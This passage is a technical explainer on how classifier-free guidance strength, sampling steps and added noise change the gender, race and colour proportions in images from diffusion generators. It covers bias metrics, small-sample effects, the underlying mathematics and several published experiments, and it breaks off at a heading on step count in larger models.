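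### Averages over many prompts

A thousand images of nurses can show how a generator depicts nurses, but not how it depicts plumbers. If a study claims that guidance changes the share of women across occupations in general, the strength of its evidence depends on the number of occupations as well as the number of images. For such a claim, a confidence interval that treats every image as an independent observation is too narrow.

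Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole prompts. Yin and colleagues tested 48 objects with four templates each, or 192 combinations. To obtain an interval, they repeatedly drew 48 objects at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average each time. Shifts for the same object had a correlation of 0.184, so by the standard formula for clustered samples, the 192 combinations carry about as much information as 124 independent ones. Adding objects would therefore help more than adding templates.

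For researchers who train their own small generators, results can also vary between training runs. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) trained image classifiers several times with different random seeds and found that bias fluctuated between runs even when accuracy barely changed. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without error bars. An interval calculated over images describes only one trained model, so a claim about a training method needs several training runs.

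### Choosing a metric

The same change can look large, small or absent depending on the metric. The table below applies five common metrics to three hypothetical changes in the share of men.

| Metric | 70% to 90% | 70% to 30% | 95% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | +20 | −40 | +4 |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 0.18 | 5.2 |
| Change in distance from an even split | +20 points | 0 | +4 points |
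| Total variation distance | 20 points | 40 points | 4 points |
| Change in entropy (bits) | −0.41 | 0 | −0.21 |

The difference in percentage points is the easiest measure to understand and shows whether the share rose or fell, but it becomes misleading near 100%. If 98% of the training images show men, amplification cannot exceed 2 points, even if the generator never draws a woman. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of lawyers, and the share of men varied from 94.9% to 98.7% with the number of sampling steps. That is a difference of only 3.8 points, but the share of women varied from 5.1% to 1.3%, or from about one picture in 20 to one in 77.

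The odds ratio captures this change. The odds of an image showing a man are the share of men divided by the share of women, which is 18.6 at one end of that range and 75.9 at the other, a ratio of about 4.1. An increase of the same ratio would turn an even split into 80% men. But odds ratios are harder to explain and become unstable when only a few images show the rarer group, so a study of a heavily skewed association should also report the two shares.

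The distance from an even split doesn't detect reversals. In the middle column, a generator that mostly drew men now mostly draws women, but the distance is the same. Entropy, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the categories, doesn't detect reversals either. It is zero when every image falls in one category and highest when all categories are equally common, but it doesn't depend on which category is most common. Among 1,152 comparisons, Yin and colleagues found 67 in which entropy hardly changed although at least 30% of the images would have had to change category to turn one distribution into the other.

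That percentage is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares in each category. It suits attributes with many categories, such as race or colour. It doesn't show which categories grew and which shrank, so a study also needs to list them.

Other scores are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues compare the generated shares with a target by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and rescale the result so that 100% is a perfect match. Because shares are never negative, the score cannot fall below 50%, and a generator that draws only men still scores about 85% when the target is an even split. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) looks for bias without naming an attribute in advance. It counts the objects that appear in the pictures, the objects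 the generator added or omitted, and how often the image fails to match the prompt. These measures can reveal unexpected skews, but the paper rescales each one between the lowest and highest values among the models it compares, so adding another model can change every score.

### Amplification measures from classification research

Researchers developed measures of amplification for image classifiers before anyone applied the idea to image generators. The first widely used measure, from 2017, counts a pairing as skewed towards a group if that group's share exceeds an equal share, which is 50% for two groups. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) gives the formulas for this measure and for the directional measure that Wang and Russakovsky proposed to replace it.

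Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the problem using a photo collection with about 2.5 times as many men as women. The older measure associates ovens with men because men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, even though that is below men's share of the whole collection. When a classifier strengthened the link between women and ovens, the older measure therefore recorded a 10-point reduction in bias.

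Their measure uses the overall share as its reference point and separates two directions of influence, from a person's gender to the predicted activity or object and the reverse. For an underspecified prompt such as "a photo of a nurse", only the second direction applies, because the prompt supplies the occupation and the generator supplies the gender. For one pairing, the measure is the generated frequency minus the training frequency, with the sign reversed if the attribute is rarer with that concept than overall.

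This reference point helps separate a stereotype about one occupation from a general tendency to draw men. Suppose a generator draws men in 75% of all its pictures and 60% of its pictures of florists. Its florists lean male compared with an even split but female compared with its output overall. If tuning raises both figures by 5 points, the generator draws more men but doesn't tie florists more closely to either gender. Reporting the average share of men over all prompts beside the share for each occupation lets readers distinguish the two effects. Wang and Russakovsky also recommend reporting each pairing separately, because increases and decreases cancel in an average.

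A later measure, *DPA* (2024), trains a second model to predict one label from the other and compares how well it does on the true labels and on the classifier's predictions. For a single attribute and a fixed prompt, the difference between two shares measures exaggeration more directly.

### Why small samples create apparent shifts

Suppose men appear in 70% of a generator's images on average. If a researcher draws two sets of 100 images at the same settings, the measured shares of men will differ by about 5 percentage points on average. Over many repetitions, the positive and negative differences cancel out. If the researcher uses absolute differences, they no longer cancel, and every chance difference counts as a shift.

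Chance inflates any metric built from absolute differences or extremes. Kim and colleagues, for example, use a bias range, the highest minus the lowest share of a group across the guidance scales tested. If the true share were 70% at each of five guidance scales, with 100 images per scale, chance alone would produce a range of about 11 points on average.

The same effect weakens one result in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, which measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of the share of men across its five templates. The average standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But each template had only 20 images. If the true share were 75% for all five templates, independent samples of that size would still give a standard deviation of about 9 points. Chance probably accounts for a large part of the reported sensitivity, and the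 increase between versions is less certain than it looks.

Chance differences between samples add up as the number of categories grows. Yin and colleagues simulated pairs of samples, each with 64 labels spread over 11 categories, to compare several estimators. When both samples came from the same distribution, the total variation distance between them averaged about 20 points. Without adjustment, this measure indicated a change in 98% of the cases where none existed.

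Their first remedy subtracts the distance that chance would produce from the observed distance. They estimate the chance distance by repeatedly drawing two random samples from the slow generator's own labels and averaging the distances between them. This removed nearly all of the inflation and ranked the generators well. But the intervals around the adjusted score were still unreliable, and the method flagged a false change in 56% of cases.

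The second remedy, cross-fitting, produces a measure of change that can be negative as well as positive. The researcher splits the images into two halves and uses the first only to predict which categories grew and which shrank. In the second half, categories that move in the predicted direction add to the total, and those that move the other way subtract from it. The researcher divides this total by two, then swaps the halves, repeats the calculation and averages the two results. If nothing has changed, the predictions from one half are unrelated to the chance differences in the other, so the additions and subtractions cancel on average. In the simulations, this method flagged a false change in 5.2% of cases, close to the intended 5%.

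Cross-fitting can underestimate a real change because small samples sometimes predict the wrong direction. For a true distance of 15 points, it detected the change in 75% of simulations with 32 images on each side and 92% with 64. When there are only two categories and researchers fix the direction in advance, such as a rise in the share of men, the signed difference and its interval are enough without cross-fitting.

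## How guidance strength changes group proportions: the mathematics

Bayes' rule predicts how much the share of men should change when a researcher raises the guidance scale, given the share at *w* = 1 and the share when the generator runs without a prompt. The prediction is a better guide to the direction of the shift than to its size, because samplers do not draw exactly from the distribution it describes.

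### From Bayes' rule to the guided prediction

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of image *x* when the generator has no prompt, and *p*(*x* | *y*) its probability given the prompt *y*. Bayes' rule connects them:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*) / *p*(*x*).

The left-hand side is the probability that an image belongs with the prompt. For "a photo of a doctor", it is higher for an image of a person with a stethoscope than for one of an empty beach. Classifier guidance, an older method, trains a separate classifier to estimate this probability. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) removed the need for that classifier. A generator that can run with and without the prompt already models *p*(*x* | *y*) and *p*(*x*), and their ratio is *p*(*y* | *x*) up to a constant.

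Samplers work with scores. The score *s*(*x*) is the direction in which a small change to a noisy image raises the logarithm of its probability fastest, and the network's estimate of the clean image supplies it. Taking logarithms turns the ratio in Bayes' rule into a difference, so the direction that makes an image fit the prompt better is *s*(*x* | *y*) − *s*(*x*). Guidance starts from the unprompted score and adds *w* times this difference:

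*s*(*x*) + *w* [*s*(*x* | *y*) − *s*(*x*)].

This is the score of a distribution proportional to

*p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*)^*w*,

which is the target distribution of guidance. Above *w* = 1, images that fit the prompt especially well get extra weight. If one image is twice as likely as another to belong with the prompt, its advantage is a factor of two at *w* = 1 and a factor of four at *w* = 2.

Ho and Salimans write the guided score as (1 + *w*) *s*(*x* | *y*) − *w* *s*(*x*), so their *w* is 1 less than the scale used above. Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5 would be 6.5 in their notation. Confusing the two conventions matters most at low values, because *w* = 1 leaves *p*(*y* | *x*) unchanged in the convention above but squares it in theirs.

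### Two groups

Suppose that *p*(*y* | *x*) depends only on whether the picture shows a man or a woman. Writing odds(0) for the unprompted odds of a man and odds(1) for the odds at *w* = 1, the target has

odds(*w*) = odds(0) × [odds(1) / odds(0)]^*w*.

Each increase of 1 in *w* therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor. If men and women are equally common without a prompt and 70% of the prompted images show men at *w* = 1, that factor is 7/3. The odds of an image showing a man are then 5.4 at *w* = 2 (84.5% men) and 12.7 at *w* = 3 (92.7% men).

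The table keeps the prompted share at 70% and changes only the unprompted share.

| Guidance scale | 50% men unprompted | 70% men unprompted | 80% men unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 70% | 57.6% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 70% | 44.3% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 70% | 21.3% |
| 7.5 | 99.8% | 70% | 6.6% |

In the last column, most of the doctors are men, but women make up a larger share of doctors than of the people the generator draws without a prompt. A picture of a woman is therefore more likely than a picture of a man to show a doctor, so guidance raises the share of women, who are the majority by *w* = 3.

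Guidance enlarges the difference between the prompted and the unprompted distribution. It widens the majority's lead only when the prompt has already raised the majority's share. Wang and Russakovsky's measure of amplification uses a similar comparison. The model bias is the same in all three columns, but at *w* = 2 the guidance bias is +14.5 points in the first, zero in the second and −12.4 in the third. Kim and colleagues found that guidance moved the share towards an even split in some occupations and away from it in many others.

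Applying the formula requires generating and labelling images from the null prompt. Many of these images may show no people. They add work but can be discarded, because the formula needs only the ratio of men to women. In the first column, the share of men rises 14.5 points between *w* = 1 and *w* = 2 but only about 1 point between 5 and 7.5, so an experiment that started at 5 could miss nearly all of the effect.

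With more than two groups, each group's share at scale *w* is proportional to its prompted share to the power *w*, divided by its unprompted share to the power *w* − 1. Suppose three groups have unprompted shares of 70%, 20% and 10% and prompted shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. At *w* = 3, their shares are about 31%, 14% and 56%. The third group goes from smallest to largest because the prompt doubled its share. The second group falls from 20% to 14% even though the prompt left its share unchanged.

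### When group proportions stay the same

Real images also differ within each group. Some men look much more like the prompt's idea of a builder than others do. The general formula, which Kim and colleagues derive, replaces the single value for each group with an average:

share of group *a* at scale *w* ∝ (unprompted share of *a*) × (average of *p*(*y* | *x*)^*w* over unprompted images of *a*).

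The shares stay the same at every scale if these averages are equal across groups for every *w*. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition, strong demographic parity of the guidance function, which here is *p*(*y* | *x*). It requires *p*(*y* | *x*) to have the same distribution in every group at every noise level. Every power of *p*(*y* | *x*) then has the same average in every group, so the averages cancel when one group's share is divided by another's, leaving the unprompted ratio.

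Guidance can skew the gender split even when the average *p*(*y* | *x*) is the same for men and women. Suppose half the people in the unprompted images are men. For "builder", let *p*(*y* | *x*) be 0.10 for every woman, 0.18 for half of the men and 0.02 for the other half. The average is 0.10 for both genders, so men make up 50% of the images at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1. But the average square is 0.0164 for men and 0.0100 for women, so men make up 62% at *w* = 2, and the share rises to 74% at *w* = 3. This skew, which can't be seen in the shares at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1, arises because the images that fit the prompt best all show men.

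Parity is also a demanding condition because it holds the shares constant from *w* = 0 upwards, so it can be met only if adding the prompt does not change them. If nurses in the data are more often women than people in general are, a generator that reproduces the data accurately cannot meet this condition with an ordinary null prompt. Kim and colleagues' correction therefore changes the null prompt.

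A single scale also cannot strengthen the occupation without affecting gender. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, show this problem in generators that take a list of attributes instead of a sentence. When they change one attribute of an existing image, a global scale also exaggerates the attributes that should stay fixed. They give each group of attributes its own scale, which works only because the attributes enter the network separately. But with the prompt "a photo of a nurse", the network receives gender only through its association with "nurse".

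### Why samplers miss the target

The formulas above describe finished images, but a sampler applies guidance to noisy ones. To reach the target exactly, it would need the average of *p*(*y* | *x*)^*w* over all the clean images that a noisy image could become. It instead uses the average of *p*(*y* | *x*), raised to the power *w*. If a noisy image is equally likely to become a clean image with *p*(*y* | *x*) = 0.18 or one with *p*(*y* | *x*) = 0.02, the correct quantity at *w* = 2 is 0.0164, but the sampler uses 0.0100. The two quantities are equal at *w* = 1, so the error arises only with guidance.

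Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, work out the consequences exactly for a simple case in which each "image" is a single number. The numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, with variance 2 without a prompt and variance 1 with the prompt. To turn this into group shares, suppose that values above 1 show the rarer group.

| Distribution | Variance | Share of the rarer group |
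|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 2 | 24.0% |
| Prompt, *w* = 1 | 1 | 15.9% |
| Target, *w* = 3 | 0.50 | 7.9% |
| Sampler that adds fresh noise, *w* = 3 | 0.39 | 5.4% |
| Deterministic sampler, *w* = 3 | 0.25 | 2.3% |

Both samplers overshoot the target, and their results differ, although they would produce the same distribution without guidance. The output therefore depends on the sampler as well as the guidance scale. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two kinds of sampler often behave similarly in practice, so the gap in this example is probably larger than a user would see.

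They also prove that, with very small steps, guidance with fresh noise is equivalent to alternating between a predictor step, which denoises towards the ordinary prompted distribution, and a corrector step, which nudges the image towards a noisy version of the target with exponent 2*w* − 1. For the generator with an even unprompted split, the predictor alone would leave men at 70%. At *w* = 2 the exponent is 3, so running the corrector to completion on clean images would give 92.7% men instead of the target's 84.5%. But the actual corrector takes only one small step at each noise level, so the theorem gives no simple formula for the share of men.

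Guidance can change the proportions even when it leaves the target unchanged. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, consider two classes of image that never overlap. For a clean image, *p*(*y* | *x*) is then either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power makes no difference, so the target is the same at every scale above zero. They prove that a deterministic sampler nevertheless pushes its images towards the edge of the requested class farthest from the other class, because noise makes the classes overlap and so gives guidance a direction to push in. If the women in the requested class looked more like the other class than the men did, guidance could remove them, even though *p*(*y* | *x*) is equal for clean images of both groups and the target preserves the women's share.

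Kim and colleagues prove that parity carries over to the sampler's output in one idealised setting, where images are normally distributed and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the exponential of a linear function. In that setting, the quantity the sampler uses differs from the correct one only by a constant factor. For real networks, they treat parity as an approximate condition.

### Groups as separate clusters

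Images of men and women form at least two clusters, so a bell curve with one peak is a poor model of them. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, study prompts whose images form several clusters of unequal size. Early in sampling, when the image is mostly noise, guidance pulls it towards a magnified average of the clusters, which lies nearer the larger one. When the clusters separate, a region of noisy images still leads to the smaller cluster. This region does not depend on *w*, but fewer images reach it because of the early pull. Late in sampling, guidance only makes the images within each cluster more alike. If this account is right, the guidance applied in the early steps largely determines the group proportions.

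Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, obtain an exact formula for a similar model with a deterministic sampler. In their model, the unprompted distribution is a single bell curve, and the prompted clusters all lie at the same distance from its centre. They show that guided sampling would preserve the clusters' proportions if the starting noise had *w* times its usual variance. Real samplers use the usual variance, so their starting points lie closer to zero. With two clusters in one dimension, starting points near zero lead to the larger cluster, so its share grows.

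Their result implies that if the clusters are well separated and the larger one has 70% of the images at *w* = 1, its share at scale *w* is Φ(√*w* × Φ⁻¹(0.7)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first column of the earlier table gives the target for the same model.

| Guidance scale | Target | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
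| 2 | 84.5% | 77.1% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 81.8% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 88.0% |
| 7.5 | 99.8% | 92.5% |

The sampler moves the share in the predicted direction, but at *w* = 2 only about half as far as predicted. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, the sampler moved further than the target, so the target is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the shift.

Pfrommer and colleagues emphasise that the collapse is bounded, meaning that guidance can gather images only so tightly around the one generated from zero noise. This limit does not guarantee the rarer group a minimum share. In the one-dimensional formula, that group's share still approaches zero as *w* grows, though more slowly than in the target. The researchers also tested a large generator, FLUX-Klein-9B, on prompts whose images split almost evenly at *w* = 1, for example between subjects facing left and right. As guidance increased, the images shifted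 towards the version that appeared when the researchers removed the coarse structure from the starting noise, but some variety remained.

Both cluster models assume an unprompted distribution with a single peak, which favours neither group in the two-cluster examples. They therefore represent the case where the unprompted split is even, and cannot show how far a sampler would follow the reverse case, in which guidance shrinks the majority.

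Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, give a formula that does not assume any particular shape. A deterministic sampler draws from the target multiplied by

exp(−½ *w*(*w* − 1) × *D*),

where *D* adds up the squared difference between the prompted and unprompted scores along the path that leads to the image, weighted by the noise schedule. Images lose weight if the two predictions disagreed strongly on the way to them. If those disagreements are larger on the paths to pictures of women, women lose more than the target predicts. If they are larger for men, the correction works the other way. Group shares alone cannot reveal which applies, because *D* depends on the whole path. With a standard schedule and constant guidance, the noisiest steps carry far more weight in the correction, which fits Jin and colleagues' conclusion that early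 guidance matters most for the choice between clusters.

### When the network makes errors

These results assume that the network's scores are exact, except in one part of Chidambaram and colleagues' analysis. There, they construct examples in which an arbitrarily small score error sends most samples outside the range of the data when the guidance scale is large enough. At very high scales, a change in a group's measured share may therefore reflect malformed images that the classifier cannot label reliably.

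Moderate guidance can instead reduce errors. Bradley and Nakkiran trained a small network on a distribution in which one cluster held about 48% of the data and eleven others held about 5% each. The network's scores were most accurate near the large cluster. Without guidance, many samples were faulty, landing where there was almost no data. At *w* = 3, samples gathered around the large cluster and the faulty ones mostly disappeared, but so did much of the variety. Lowering *w* to recover the rarer clusters would also bring back the faulty samples.

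## What experiments on guidance scale, step count and noise found

Raising the guidance scale increases the majority group's share of the images in most experiments but reduces it in some. The results for step count and added noise are less consistent. The clearest evidence comes from experiments on small generators trained on data with a known skew.

### Guidance in models with a known skew

Roos and colleagues trained generators on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Each digit had a usual colour, such as red for 0, which appeared in a fixed share of its training images. They asked the generators for a digit without naming a colour, much as a prompt for a nurse doesn't specify gender. A simple program labelled each generated image with the nearest background colour, so labelling errors hardly matter here.

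Roos and colleagues tested guidance on images of two digits and two colours, with the usual colour behind the digit in 90% of the training images. They used a deterministic sampler with 10 steps. Judging by their graph, the usual colour appeared in about 78% of the images without guidance (*w* = 1), which understated the skew by about 12 points, and in about 95% at *w* = 11, which exaggerated it by about 5. Guidance added about 17 points in total, but comparing the guided output with the training data would show only about 5 of them.

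In a similar test by Kim and colleagues, the share of training images with red backgrounds ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Without guidance (*w* = 1), the shares in the model's output were within about 2 percentage points of those in the training data. Unguided models thus vary in how closely their output matches the training data. About two thirds of the change in the output happened between the two lowest guidance scales.

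Kim and colleagues also guided one generator with two classifiers, one trained on the original data and one on data with the colour shares reversed. The classifiers shifted the colour shares in opposite directions. Since the generator's weights were the same, the guidance signal determined the direction.

A clean picture of a 0 is recognisable on any background, so the target distribution should barely change in these digit tests, as with the two non-overlapping classes that Chidambaram and colleagues studied. The shift must arise while the image is still noisy, when the background colour is easier to see than the digit's shape. In ten sample runs by Roos and colleagues, the final colour of several digits could be guessed once the noise level had fallen from 80 to about 15, when the image was still very noisy. Something similar could happen with a male nurse, even if he would be clearly recognisable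 as a nurse in the finished picture.

With ten digits and ten colours, strong guidance weakened some of the usual pairings. In sample images at *w* = 13, the digits 0 to 5, whose usual colours are vivid, such as red and cyan, had those colours even more often than in the training data. The usual colours of 6, 7 and 8 became rarer. Grey, the usual colour of 9, disappeared, although it was the background for 90% of the nines in the training data. Guidance pushes each digit's colour away from the average over all digits, which is close to grey. This is an extreme case of guidance shrinking a majority because the images for a prompt resemble those generated without one.

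The effect in some of these runs may be a different size under ordinary classifier-free guidance. In those runs, Roos and colleagues calculated the unprompted score by averaging the scores for all the digits, weighted by how common each digit is. The exact formula also gives more weight to digits that the noisy image already resembles. With the simpler average, guidance continues to change an image that is already clearly a 0, when the exact guidance term would have faded.

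Their test on faces adds less evidence about guidance than it seems to, because the skew of the training data is unclear. The dataset, BFFHQ, pairs "young" with women and "old" with men. Roos and colleagues describe it as 95% skewed and use that figure in one graph, but they label the guidance graph and another one 99.5%. They probably trained on two versions of the dataset. If 99.5% is right for the guidance test, the output could exceed the data by at most half a point, so the test could show a reduction but hardly any amplification. The baseline also affects whether a result counts as amplification or reduction, because an output of 97% would be 2 points above a 95% baseline but 2.5 points below a 99.5% one.

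### Guidance sweeps on public generators

Kim and colleagues tested three text-to-image generators on 33 occupations. For each occupation and guidance scale, they generated 100 images with each of three seeds from the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an {occupation}". A detector checked that each image contained a person, and CLIP labelled the person's gender. They discarded images if CLIP was less than 70% confident.

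| Generator | Guidance scales tested | Default scale | Largest distance from an even split, averaged over occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1.5 to 7.5 | 7.0 | 43.0 points |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B Base | 1.0 to 5.0 | 4.0 | 44.3 points |

The last column measures total bias, with an even split as the target. The bias range averaged 15.9 points on FLUX.2 and 9.9 points in a separate test of Stable Diffusion 3 with four prompt templates. Only the FLUX.2 sweep includes *w* = 1. The lowest scale for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 2.5, so a smaller range for that model would not show that guidance affects it less.

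Chance also contributes to the 15.9 points. If Kim and colleagues calculated the range separately for each seed, as their error margins suggest, each share is based on at most 100 images. An occupation whose true share of men stayed at 90% would then have an average range of about 7 points if the images at each scale were independent, and less if they reused the same starting noise. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the FLUX.2 result, but the true average shift is probably somewhat smaller than 15.9 points.

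In a second pattern, which is harder to attribute to chance, occupations with similar shares of women at a low guidance scale tended to shift by similar amounts at a high one. When Kim and colleagues plotted the high-scale share against the low-scale share, a smooth curve accounted for 88–96% of the variation between occupations and templates. Rewording the prompt could change the starting share enough to reverse the direction of the shift for some occupations.

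Guidance did not always increase the majority racial group's share either. On Stable Diffusion 3, using four racial categories, it increased that share among authors but reduced it among singers and scientists. Among photographers, the shares of two groups grew. The largest difference between any two guidance scales averaged 20.2 points in total variation distance, a measure that chance also inflates.

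### Why male-majority occupations shifted more

Kim and colleagues then tested 25 occupations for which US workforce figures were available, using four prompt templates for each. For each occupation and template, they checked whether the gender that makes up most of that occupation's workforce had a larger share of the generated images at a high guidance scale than at a low one.

| | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.2 |
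|---|---|---|
| Male-majority combinations in which men gained | 75.0% (39 of 52) | 96.2% (50 of 52) |
| Female-majority combinations in which women gained | 70.8% (34 of 48) | 39.6% (19 of 48) |
| Average gain for men, where they gained | 8.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Average gain for women, where they gained | 5.2 points | 13.1 points |

On Stable Diffusion 3, the difference between 75.0% and 70.8% is too small to show that male majorities grow more often. The difference on FLUX.2 is far too large to plausibly be due to chance, although the four templates for each occupation are not independent tests, and writers, authors and poets share a single workforce figure.

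These percentages use the workforce to decide which gender is the majority. Women are 66.8% of American writers and authors, but a generator might draw mostly men for "author" at a low guidance scale. If more guidance then raised the share of men further, it would exaggerate the generator's own skew but appear in the table as a failure to amplify the female majority. The 39.6% therefore doesn't mean that guidance had no effect on the other 60% of those combinations.

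Kim and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the null prompt. In the two-group formula, guidance leaves a group's share unchanged if it is the same with and without the prompt. On their plots, the fitted curve crosses the line of no change at 61% women for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2, so they infer that both generators produce more women than men without a prompt. An occupation with 55% women at *w* = 1 would then have a smaller share of women than the unprompted images, and guidance would push it towards men. With an unprompted share of 63%, the formula gives a target share of about 24% women at *w* = 5.

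To test this explanation, they shifted the null prompt's encoding towards "male" without changing the generator's weights. The crossing points moved to 52% and 50%. The difference in average amplification between the two sides of the crossing fell from 3.8 to 0.3 points on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2. This is good evidence that the null prompt contributes to the asymmetry. It could account for nearly all of the asymmetry on Stable Diffusion 3, but more than half of the difference remained on FLUX.2.

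The crossing point is an indirect estimate of what a generator draws without a prompt. In the digit experiment, where exactly 50% of the training images had red backgrounds, the curve crossed at 45%. An error of that size would still leave the two text-to-image models leaning female, but labelling images generated from the null prompt would check this more directly. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may have created this lean by rebalancing gender during training. If so, having more women in the unprompted images would make guidance push more occupations towards men. This is a guess, because the training data are not public.

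### A guidance range that includes ordinary conditioning

Kim and colleagues also used a classifier to guide a generator trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, towards blond hair. The share of women varied by 39.2 points across guidance scales from 0 to 13, and by 20.6 points for smiling faces. This variation is easy to mistake for exaggeration.

But the generator was unconditional, so at *w* = 0, where the range starts, it generated faces of all kinds. Much of the 39.2 points could therefore come from guiding it toward blond hair at all, rather than from making that guidance stronger.

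Women make up 58.32% of CelebA and blond men 0.86%, according to *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*. About 15% of the people in CelebA have blond hair, so about 94% of the blond people are women. When conditioned on blond hair, a generator that reproduced the data perfectly would go from 58% women at *w* = 0 to 94% at *w* = 1, a change of 36 points with no amplification. Higher scales could add at most another 6 points, by removing every man. Smiling people in CelebA are also more often women than people in the dataset overall, so some of the 20.6 points may likewise reflect the data rather than amplification. The FLUX.2 sweep avoids this problem because it starts at *w* = 1.

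### Guidance also strengthens attributes that should stay fixed

Xia and colleagues edited one attribute of an image with a single guidance scale and measured how much the other attributes strengthened. A separate classifier scored how clearly each attribute appeared. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random image without it.

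In chest X-rays edited to change the patient's sex, raising the guidance scale above 1 increased the AUROC by 10.7 points for attributes that should have stayed fixed. Giving sex its own scale reduced that increase to 0.6 points, while the AUROC for sex still rose by 7.6. On celebrity faces, another editing method with a single scale raised the AUROC by 12.9 points for smiling and 3.0 for gender. With separate scales, the AUROC rose by 13.1 points for smiling and fell by 1.5 for gender.

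These figures measure how recognisable an attribute is, so they cannot show that the share of men or women changed. If a generator produced the same number of men and women but made the men look more stereotypically masculine, the AUROC for gender would rise, but a headcount would not detect the exaggeration.

Some of the example images come closer to showing a skewed association. In one, strong guidance towards a smile also made the person look older and added glasses, which the researchers had not requested. Similarly, when Xia and colleagues changed breast density in mammograms, using a single high guidance scale added circular skin markers to an example image. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

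### Step count and added noise

Roos and colleagues next varied the sampling process. Their main sampler can add fresh noise before each denoising step. A setting called churn controls the amount, and a second setting limits the noise to a chosen part of the run. The sampler is deterministic at zero churn.

Adding noise produced fewer rare images, although they had expected departures from the deterministic path to produce more. For the ten-digit model, the usual colour appeared less often than in the training data with few sampling steps and more often with many. More churn also made the usual colour more common. The table gives approximate readings from their graphs.

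| Training images | Training frequency | Generated frequency | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits with coloured backgrounds | 90% | 70% to 95% | Steps and the window for added noise |
| Digits with two-colour backgrounds, left half | 90% | 84% to 93% | Steps and churn |
| Digits with two-colour backgrounds, right half | 70% | 62% to 74% | Steps and churn |
| Faces, age paired with gender | 95% | 93% to 96% | Steps, with heavy churn |

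The total shift for the faces was about 3 points. A vision-language model labelled gender, so a small constant error could change whether the output appears to be above or below 95%. That error would not explain a steady rise with step count unless the labeller's accuracy also changed.

Roos and colleagues report another range, from 46% to 74%, which they attribute to step count alone. But the graph they cite shows a model trained on data with a 99.5% skew, and its output stays above 98%. The range would better fit another of their models, which was trained on data with a 70% skew.

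The timing of the noise also mattered. The noise level runs from 80 at the start to zero in the finished picture. Fresh noise added at levels above about 40 or below about 5 had almost no effect on the colour shares. The colour may not yet be settled at the highest levels, and it is already fixed at the lowest. In sample runs, colours became recognisable at a level of about 15, which fits this middle range. The researchers didn't repeat the timing test on faces or Stable Diffusion.

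### Does their explanation hold?

Roos and colleagues offer two linked explanations. With few steps, numerical errors push the image off its path early on, and later steps bring it back to a realistic picture that may be of the rarer kind. Fresh noise makes the image jump between paths. Most jumps land on a path to the usual colour because most paths lead there, and more noisy steps mean more jumps.

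Numerical error from long steps does not explain the shortage of usual colours in the small models. If it did, a deterministic sampler with few steps would show the same shortage, and more steps would remove it. But the shares hardly changed with step count when churn was zero. The two-digit model stayed well below the training frequency of 90% even when the deterministic sampler took 200 steps.

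A simpler explanation for the step effect is that more steps let the sampler add more noise. In this sampler, each step raises the noise level by a proportion equal to churn divided by the number of steps, up to a limit of about 41%. At a churn of 80, any run with fewer than about 193 steps reaches the limit, so a run with 100 steps adds noise ten times as often as one with 10 steps, by the same proportion each time. At a churn of 1, none of the tested runs reach the limit, so extra steps only divide the same total into smaller amounts. This fits the finding that step count began to matter at a churn of about 10.

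The idea of jumping between paths explains part of the rise. Suppose 70% of images are heading for the usual colour, and fresh noise puts every image on a new path, 90% of which lead to that colour, matching its frequency in the training data. Of the images heading for another colour, 90% switch to the usual one, which is 27% of all images. Of those heading for the usual colour, 10% switch away, which is 7% of all images, so the share rises from 70% to 90%. After that, 9% of all images switch each way, and further jumps leave the share at 90%. Jumps can therefore bring the output up to the training frequency, but not past it unless the network already exaggerates the usual colour at those noise levels.

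That points to errors in the network's estimates. If the estimates were exact and the steps small enough, the deterministic and noisy samplers would produce the same distribution at *w* = 1. Roos and colleagues suggest that a very large number of steps reveals the distribution the model has learned. But even with many steps, the same digit model produces different results with and without added noise, so anyone describing what a model has learned has to specify the sampler.

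Because noise increased the skew, it is of limited use as a remedy. Roos and colleagues call the increase surprising in their conference slides and ask whether the noise corrects early numerical errors. In the supplement, they still suggest that adding noise early could reduce the skew, but their own measurements contradict this.

### Step count in larger models

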